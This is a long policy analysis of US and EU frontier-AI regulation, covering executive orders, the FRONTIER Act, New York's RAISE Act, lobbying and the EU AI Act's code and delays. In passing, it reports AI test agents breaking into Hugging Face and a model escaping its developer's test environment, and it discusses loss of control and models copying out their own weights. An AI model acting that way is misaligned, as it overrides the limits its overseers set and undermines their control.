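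These old statutes let the president use the order to collect information from companies, but they offered no obvious way to require that a model be safe before its release.

The order also contained a plan for turning advice into binding rules. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to write AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. White House officials then had 240 days to work with agencies on making suitable parts of the guidelines compulsory. Even if officials had met both deadlines, this stage would have ended on 23 December 2024, four weeks before the next president took office. The order also used public money as an incentive, by requiring agencies that fund life-sciences research to make their grant holders buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed a screening framework.

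Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. He needed no vote or hearing and did not have to show that the risks had fallen. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation that would have given the reporting duty a firmer legal basis and required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule. Withdrawing a finished regulation normally takes months of public notice and comment, and Congress can repeal a statute only by passing another one.

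According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), the new administration removed or revised several earlier requirements and dropped a rule on AI chip exports before it took effect, but kept the government's AI Safety Institute under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models. The Congressional Research Service says it expands voluntary security oversight but does not require licensing or approval before release. Trump's successor could revoke that order just as quickly.

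Biden's order still had some value. It came into force within months, when Congress had not agreed on even an outline of a law, and it temporarily gave officials a legal right to see test results that nobody outside the companies could otherwise demand. But now that the order has been revoked, the United States has made no net progress by the measure of delay used here.

### From the Senate's forums to a 99 to 1 vote

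Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted senators to learn about AI before they wrote laws on it. Between September and December 2023 he held nine closed forums with company heads, researchers, unions and civil-rights groups. At the first, he asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and everyone in the room raised a hand. The road map that he and three colleagues published in May 2024 called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research but left the Senate's ordinary committees to work out the safety rules.

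Senators could have taken up a stricter plan from Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who wanted an independent body to license developers of the most advanced models. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists their framework and Schumer's initiative as the more restrictive proposals then in Congress.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, attributes their limited results to a shared belief that AI development is inevitable. Industry witnesses kept telling senators that nobody could stop the technology, and Blumenthal came to say of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". The study concludes that he would not consider regulation to slow development, even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. That conclusion seems too strong, because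 Blumenthal was proposing a licensing system, which can slow development a good deal. In September 2025 he and Hawley went further and introduced a bill for compulsory federal testing of advanced models, which has not become law. Belief in inevitability may explain why a pause was never seriously considered, but not why bills short of a pause also stalled.

A simpler explanation is that members of Congress disagreed with one another. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, but a lack of consensus made comprehensive legislation unlikely. The states were already acting faster than Congress.

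Many Republicans and technology companies saw the growing number of state laws as the problem. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic by which a minority prolongs debate to prevent a vote. To satisfy the budget rules, senators tied the ban on enforcement to federal money for broadband.

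On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out. The margin overstates how much senators agreed, since even Ted Cruz, the Republican who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. But the opposition was broad. Republican governors objected to losing their powers, and Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who moved to strike the ban, feared it would override state laws that protect children and musicians. The ban would have displaced state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so senators could dislike it without having a view on frontier AI.

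Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over those laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered most burdensome, and threatened to withhold broadband funds from some states. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law. Trump needed a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that, and the order also directed his advisers to draft a legislative proposal.

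The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). None of these aims concerns the catastrophic risks that California's law addresses.

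### Do AI bills fail more often than other bills?

*Position*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) on the gap between AI development and regulation, analysed all US AI-related bills introduced from 2017 to 2025 and found that only 4.23% had reached any terminal outcome. It identified three main features associated with stalling. Committee chairs "pigeonhole" bills by never scheduling a vote, bills with several sponsors are hard to coordinate, and legislators know much less about the technology than the companies do.

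The 4.23% figure gives no reason to think that AI bills do worse than other bills. Members of Congress introduced well over 15,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, and 274 of them, under 2%, became law. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 4.23% counts any terminal outcome, which can include a defeat or a veto. Most bills on every subject fail because committees never act on them. To show that AI has a special problem, researchers would have to compare AI bills with bills of similar scope on other subjects, introduced in the same years. The state figures are at least suggestive, since 14 of the 191 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2023, or about 7%, became law that year.

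Counting bills has another weakness, because Congress often copies the text of a small bill into a large one that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. The small bill then counts as a failure even though its text became law.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal AI documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on 24 kinds of risk, giving credit for detail only if the document described specific measures for dealing with the risk, typically in a paragraph or more.

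| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of these, documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Risks from many AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 |

Only about one document in eighteen mentioned that an AI system might pursue goals of its own, a possibility central to the safety debate since before 2023. Officials had written even less about groups of interacting agents by January 2026, six months before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. Hung and colleagues warn that their counts give a minor document as much weight as a major executive order and leave out general laws that may apply to AI without naming it. The scores also depend on a language model's reading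 of the documents. But the pattern is too lopsided for such errors to explain all of it, and it suggests that lawmakers can introduce many AI bills without making much effort to prevent catastrophe.

The same study found that some measures took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment. One took 664 days, long enough for METR's time horizon to grow about ninefold if it doubled every seven months, or more than fortyfold if it doubled every four. That measure was a section on research fellowships at the National Weather Service that mentions AI as a possible topic. Nobody had much reason to hurry, so it is a poor guide to how fast Congress could act on something it thought urgent. However, a frontier safety bill has many powerful opponents, which this measure did not.

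### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal safety bill began as a compromise over state laws. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that they argue a policy on such an important technology will last only if both parties write it.

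The 269-page draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and pay up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the immediate objections. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft turned the floor that state laws provide into "a federal ceiling". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. Some conservatives also opposed preemption, including the Texas Republican Chip Roy, who called it a "non-starter", according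 to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Obernolte and Trahan came back with a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, whose title abbreviates to FRONTIER. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the revision, they removed the sections on jobs, cybersecurity and research and kept the safety rules. They also narrowed the preemption, which had covered model development in general, to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting.

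Sources differ on when Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The legislative history in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives Thursday, 23 July 2026, the same date as the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* gives the day as a Tuesday, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) puts the introduction in June, the month of the discussion draft.

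The bill sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tier below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government |
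| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Give a licensed independent verification organisation continuing access; it reports at least every six months |

A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, license the verifiers and receive the reports. SB 53 sets no minimum requirements for frameworks. The spending test would also cover laboratories that spend billions on research but have too little revenue to count as large under SB 53, once their revenue over three years exceeded $50 million.

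An auditor checks each year whether the company did what its framework promised, while the verification organisation continually assesses whether the framework is good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the safeguards must be adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a model will help to cause a disaster. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could also use those benefits to justify a good deal of danger.

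The bill defines a critical safety incident much more broadly than SB 53 does. Loss of control over a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does unauthorized access to a model's weights. The July break-in at Hugging Face would therefore have been much more likely to qualify. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, cited a model's recent escape from its developer's test environment as a reason for the bill. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and the company would again be the first to decide whether it had happened.

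The Secretary of Commerce could also stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings, last 90 days and be renewable only on fresh findings. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

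Two weaknesses of the July bill have attracted less comment. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing. The preemption clause may also last longer than June's, which would have lapsed after three years. The summary of the bill mentions no end date. It lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the third state law on frontier safety, as the clause's targets.

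ARI acknowledged that the bill was better than the June draft but still objected to the preemption and noted that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank, supported the bill. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, called it imperfect but said that Congress needed a bill that could pass.

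The bill has not passed. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and LegiScan lists no action after that day. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### New York's RAISE Act and the money around it

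New York's RAISE Act lost most of its force after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Alex Bores sponsored the bill in the State Assembly and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the State Senate. The version that passed had a release ban like the one in SB 1047 and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill, and companies lobbied her in the meantime. Her office proposed replacing most of the text with language from SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September. In December she and the sponsors agreed on a version close to the California law, and she signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would pass the agreed changes, which they did early in 2026. The changes removed the release ban and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors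 kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California, and secured an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the large developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Lobbying was probably only part of the reason for these cuts. Hochul's changes were close to what the companies wanted, and they came after the bill had passed, when she alone could stop it. But she also had a reason that does not depend on lobbying. Companies can comply more easily if two large states have nearly identical rules, and California's Democratic governor had just signed a law that New York could copy. The order of events fits either explanation.

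Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan. In November 2025 he became the first target of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, which had opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025. Spending on this scale may have its greatest effect on politicians it doesn't target, because a legislator in another state considering sponsoring a similar bill can see what happened to Bores. The race is weak evidence either way, since several well-known candidates were competing and voters cared about much besides AI.

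Safety advocates also spend money, though less than the industry groups opposing them, and a good part of it comes from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and an affiliated committee ran advertisements supporting Bores. Carson, whom Roll Call quotes opposing preemption, helps to lead both that network and ARI. ARI paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. At the start of December a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, which will cost at least $1 million and is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

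Spending on direct federal lobbying has also grown. OpenAI reported about $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, and Anthropic's total rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported more than $24 million for 2024, though that covers issues from children's online safety to tax.

These filings show that companies spent money to influence policy and roughly when their interest grew, but not how much a company spent on a particular bill, which changes it asked for, or whether the lobbying had any effect. The totals are also incomplete because some of the political groups are nonprofits that do not have to name their donors. Spending also does not guarantee the result a company wants. Some of the richest companies in the world supported the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws, but only one senator voted to keep it.

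The record is more consistent with the view that money mainly helps to block or weaken laws. In New York and California, opponents needed to persuade only a governor to block or shrink a bill. To obtain preemption, the companies needed majorities in both chambers of Congress. They have so far failed for the same reason safety advocates have, which is that the American system makes it much easier to stop a law than to pass one.

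### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their majorities from January as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. These majorities let them choose which bills get a hearing, so at least some safety bills will no longer be shelved without one. They can also summon company executives to testify. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

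To pass a law over a filibuster, Senate Democrats need four Republican votes even if none of their own members defects. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would leave Democrats 11 votes short in the Senate and about 31 short in the House if every member voted. The administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. Trump prefers what he calls self-policing, as in the voluntary accord he signed with technology executives in September. According to the same analysis, comprehensive legislation may not pass before the 2028 elections unless a major AI incident changes the politics. The veto is less of an obstacle if supporters attach safety rules to a bill the president needs, such as the defence bill.

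Democrats must also decide which committee is in charge of AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take issues away from their committees. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the party leadership contest to Schumer, who has not said what he thinks of the idea. These disputes matter because each chair whose approval a bill needs can delay it. H.R. 9925, for example, went to two House committees.

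The competing proposals disagree about something more basic, which is who should be able to stop a dangerous model, and when.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the request of the Commerce Department | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
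| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar) | Congress, by the act itself | A ban on releasing superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new safety agency exists |

Anthropic gave its draft to members of Congress in the autumn. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private text. It would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and admit outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. These requirements go well beyond SB 53, but the draft gives developers more protection against orders to stop a model. The risk behind such an order would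 have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. The draft would also remove every other federal agency's power to suspend a model and override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable safeguard against politically motivated orders, but officials would have to win their case while a risk they believed to be imminent was unfolding.

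Other Democrats have their own plans. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards written by NIST, the federal standards agency, with audits before release. Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist. Trahan has a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable for some harms their systems cause. AP reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on which core ideas could be included in a final law.

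Preemption may be the hardest part to settle. Democrats mostly want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. Her version would please the groups that attacked the June draft. But the bill offered companies and many Republicans a single national standard, and without it she has less to offer in exchange for the four Republican votes she needs in the Senate.

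Congress does act on AI bills that divide it less. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits that includes protection for households from the electricity costs of data centres. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding limits on AI chip sales to China to this year's defence bill. Both subjects are complicated and involve fast-changing technology, so the pace of AI cannot be the whole reason frontier safety bills have stalled. Voters are already familiar with higher electricity bills and competition with China, and neither measure would require American developers to accept inspections.

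Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act quickly, large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. The continuing assessments would start later, up to a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. If the new Congress passed the bill unchanged and Trump signed it in March 2027, the requirement to have a framework would take effect in March 2028, 52 months after the Bletchley declaration.

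## The European Union: a law passed before the standards it needs

Unlike the US federal government, the European Union has a binding law on frontier models. Its AI Act applies in all 27 member states and covers foreign companies that sell AI there, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can fine the developers of the largest models. Most of the Act concerns AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. That part depends on technical standards that were not ready in time, and in 2026 the EU postponed it. The rules for frontier models took effect on schedule.

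### From proposal to enforcement

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" systems. The proposal classified systems as high-risk by their use, which made little sense for a model that people can use for almost anything. National governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI by 2022, but the bill had no detailed rules for developers of such systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The European Parliament added some in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then argued that codes of conduct would be enough, but negotiators agreed on binding duties in December.

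Under the final Act, anyone who supplies a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

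| Date | Step | Months since the previous step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | – | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 | 19 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 20 | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 12 | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 12 | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 16 | 79 |
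| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products apply | 8 | 87 |

The EU signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023. The EU's duties for frontier developers applied 21 months later and became enforceable after 33 months. That is slow compared with how quickly AI capabilities double, but Congress has passed nothing comparable in 37 months. The EU was partly lucky, because a large AI bill was already halfway through its legislature when ChatGPT appeared, and Parliament could add to it. If the Commission had started from nothing in 2023 and taken the same 39 months, the law would not have entered into force until 2026.

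For a year, nobody could punish companies for breaking their duties under the law. The European Commission describes this as a working period in which developers had to notify it of their most advanced models, and its AI Office, which supervises the developers, held "technical compliance dialogues" about their risk assessments. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

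### Why the high-risk rules depend on standards

EU product laws usually set a goal and leave the technical details to standards. The law requires toys to be safe, for instance, and a standard lists the tests that show it. The AI Act does the same. For example, it requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figures. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the details. If a company follows one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that it complies with the legal requirements that the standard covers.

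Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards. Their members are the national standards bodies, and many of the experts on their joint AI committee work for companies that will have to follow the standards. In May 2023 the Commission formally asked the associations for a set of AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

The task was harder than usual. The committee works by consensus among national delegations, and for the first year it was writing standards for a law whose text was still changing. It also had little to copy, because the existing international standards on AI mostly helped organizations manage risks to their own goals, while the Act is about harm to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Engineers have no agreed test of whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly enough, whereas they have tested lifts for more than a century.

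A company can comply without a standard, but it then has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means and defend that decision if a regulator disagrees. For some products, the lack of a standard also makes compliance more expensive. A company selling high-risk biometric software can check its own product only if it follows harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it must pay an outside assessor approved by a national government, and governments were late in setting up the approval system.

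Technical difficulty explains only some of the delay. Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality*, a commentary from an organization that trains diplomats, lists two further missed deadlines. Many member states did not name their enforcement authorities by August 2025, and the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline to publish legally required guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Naming an authority takes no scientific breakthrough, so the pace of AI does little to explain why governments could not do so within a year of the Act's entry into force.

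If the standards bodies did not deliver the standards, the Act allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" with the same legal effect, but those were not ready either.

### A code of practice for frontier models

Frontier developers faced a worse version of the same problem, because computer scientists know even less about measuring the risk of losing control of a model than about measuring bias in hiring. But the Act provided a quicker alternative, a code of practice, which developers can rely on to show that they are meeting their duties until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the code does not give a company the legal presumption that it complies.

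Independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others took part. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups on safety. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the Commission published the final Code, after three drafts, on 10 July, only 23 days before the duties began.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a safety framework setting out how it looks for dangers, how much risk it will accept and what it will do when a model approaches that limit. The company must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

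Before release, the company evaluates the model, compares the results with its own limits and sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

The chapter also specifies what the Act leaves vague about incident reporting. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. Signatories must report these breaches even if nobody has been hurt, which California's SB 53 usually doesn't require.

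At the 2024 Seoul summit, many of these companies had already promised to write safety frameworks. The Code gives a regulator a legal reason to read them and ask questions. Its weakness is that each company still chooses its own limit. The AI Office can object that a limit is too high, but it has no agreed scientific standard on which to base the objection.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The law still binds a company that refuses, and it must show in some other way that it complies, which gives most developers a reason to sign.

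The Code probably has some effect outside Europe. OpenAI's May 2026 framework, the basis for the Midas Project's complaint under SB 53, covers the same four risks as the Code. If OpenAI chose those risks to satisfy the Code, the Code influenced promises that California's attorney general can now enforce.

### The Digital Omnibus

In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in applying the Act. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period.

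On 19 November, four and a half months later, the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several technology laws. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the new date would depend on when standards and the system for assessing products were ready, but would be no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses.

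The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its amendments of 26 March 2026. National governments gave final approval on 29 June. The new law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original high-risk duties would have started to apply six days later.

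| Rules | Original date | New date | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
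| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | None |

The rules for general-purpose models kept their dates, although the companies had asked for a delay to those too. This counts against the popular explanation that the EU gave way mainly to Washington, because the leading American AI developers had the most to gain from delaying those rules. The delay to the high-risk rules also helps European banks, manufacturers and software firms, whose executives had signed the July letter.

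The Commission's change of mind between July and November is harder to explain by the late standards alone. The standards bodies had already missed their April deadline when the Commission denied in July that a pause was coming. By the autumn it was clearer that the standards would not be ready for August 2026 either, but political pressure had also grown. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, whose report on competitiveness was influential in Brussels, also called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

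The European Union officially justified the delay in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on the grounds that late standards and late national authorities had made the cost of compliance "heavier than expected". Without standards, thousands of companies would each have had to pay lawyers and engineers to interpret the same vague wording. Regulators in different countries might then have interpreted it differently, and a standard published a year later could have made the work useless. The expense would not necessarily have made anyone safer, and small companies would have suffered most because they have fewer people to share the work.

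By the summer of 2026 that argument was hard to answer. But the decision rewarded delay, because companies with employees on the standards committee benefit when the committee runs late, whether or not anyone slowed it down on purpose. The Commission's original proposal would have strengthened this incentive by tying the start of the duties to the standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so further delay to the standards doesn't automatically postpone the duties. Still, because a fixed date has already moved once, everyone involved has less reason to believe the next one will hold.

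The postponement will also have effects after 2027. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, a company that has lawfully sold a single unit before that date can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. A hiring tool launched in autumn 2026 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but under the new one it may never have to, as long as its design does not change significantly.

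Legislators could have taken a less drastic approach to high-risk systems by letting the duties apply a year before the fines. They had done this for general-purpose models so that companies and officials could learn together. Companies would have had some of the same costs, but the exemption would have covered fewer products.

The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the law took effect. A developer whose system could foreseeably be misused in this way must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. No harmonised standard defines those safeguards. Under the preamble, developers should match the state of the art instead. Legislators were therefore willing to impose a vague technical duty quickly when voters could easily see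 the harm, though a ban on one kind of output is simpler than a full set of rules for medical or hiring software.

The amending law took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the Act. Changing dates is much easier than writing a new regulatory system, and the approaching August deadline forced everyone to hurry. Even so, the amendment shows that the EU can legislate in well under a year when governments, Parliament and industry all want a result.

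The Omnibus was only partly a retreat, a point the National Law Review also makes. It gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and set out how the office may inspect premises and fine companies over those products.

### What specialists expected

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in two rounds in mid-2024, around the time the Act was adopted. It used a Policy Delphi, a repeated survey meant to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. Respondents separately rated how likely and how desirable each possible development was.

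| Statement | Rated it likely or very likely | Rated it desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% | None |
| Strong global rules or institutions for AI will exist by 2030 | 28% | 86% |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years | 9% | 48% |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach will remain suitable as general-purpose AI improves | 34% | Most respondents |

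The first three answers look right so far. Large models face no severe restrictions in Europe or the United States, and no strong global body exists. The respondents were not especially hopeful about the Act, and the largest group, 43%, was neutral on whether its approach would last.

Ojanen and colleagues also asked what would keep the Act effective as technology changed. Two-thirds of respondents gave the highest rating to money and staff for the AI Office and the national authorities. They ranked drafting standards with industry only fifth of six factors, yet late standards became the official reason for postponing much of the Act. The respondents were right that implementation would matter more than how cleverly the law was written, but most seem to have underestimated the role of standards in implementation. The low ranking may also have been a criticism, because 80% disagreed that the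 EU should keep relying on standards, company assessments and codes of practice, which they regarded as self-regulation. Many also saw value in a separate AI liability law, which the Commission has since withdrawn.

The panel was small and far from representative. The researchers invited 203 people, of whom 22 answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. Only two first-round respondents came from industry, so the panel's dislike of self-regulation is not surprising. If one person changed an answer, most of these figures would move by about five percentage points.

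### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began with few people for the job the panel had considered most important. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's roughly 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before it gained its powers. According to Lawfare, a study by the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The two figures may not count the same jobs, but the gap is large, and the Omnibus has since given the office more to supervise. The preamble to that law says the Commission "should allocate" adequate resources, but it doesn't give a number or provide new money.

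Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August the office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

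The office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday. One set of requests asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. A good part of this first effort therefore concerned copyright.

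Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, although Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request when the office is investigating a finished AI product. For general-purpose models, however, the Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request, so answering was probably mandatory despite the title.

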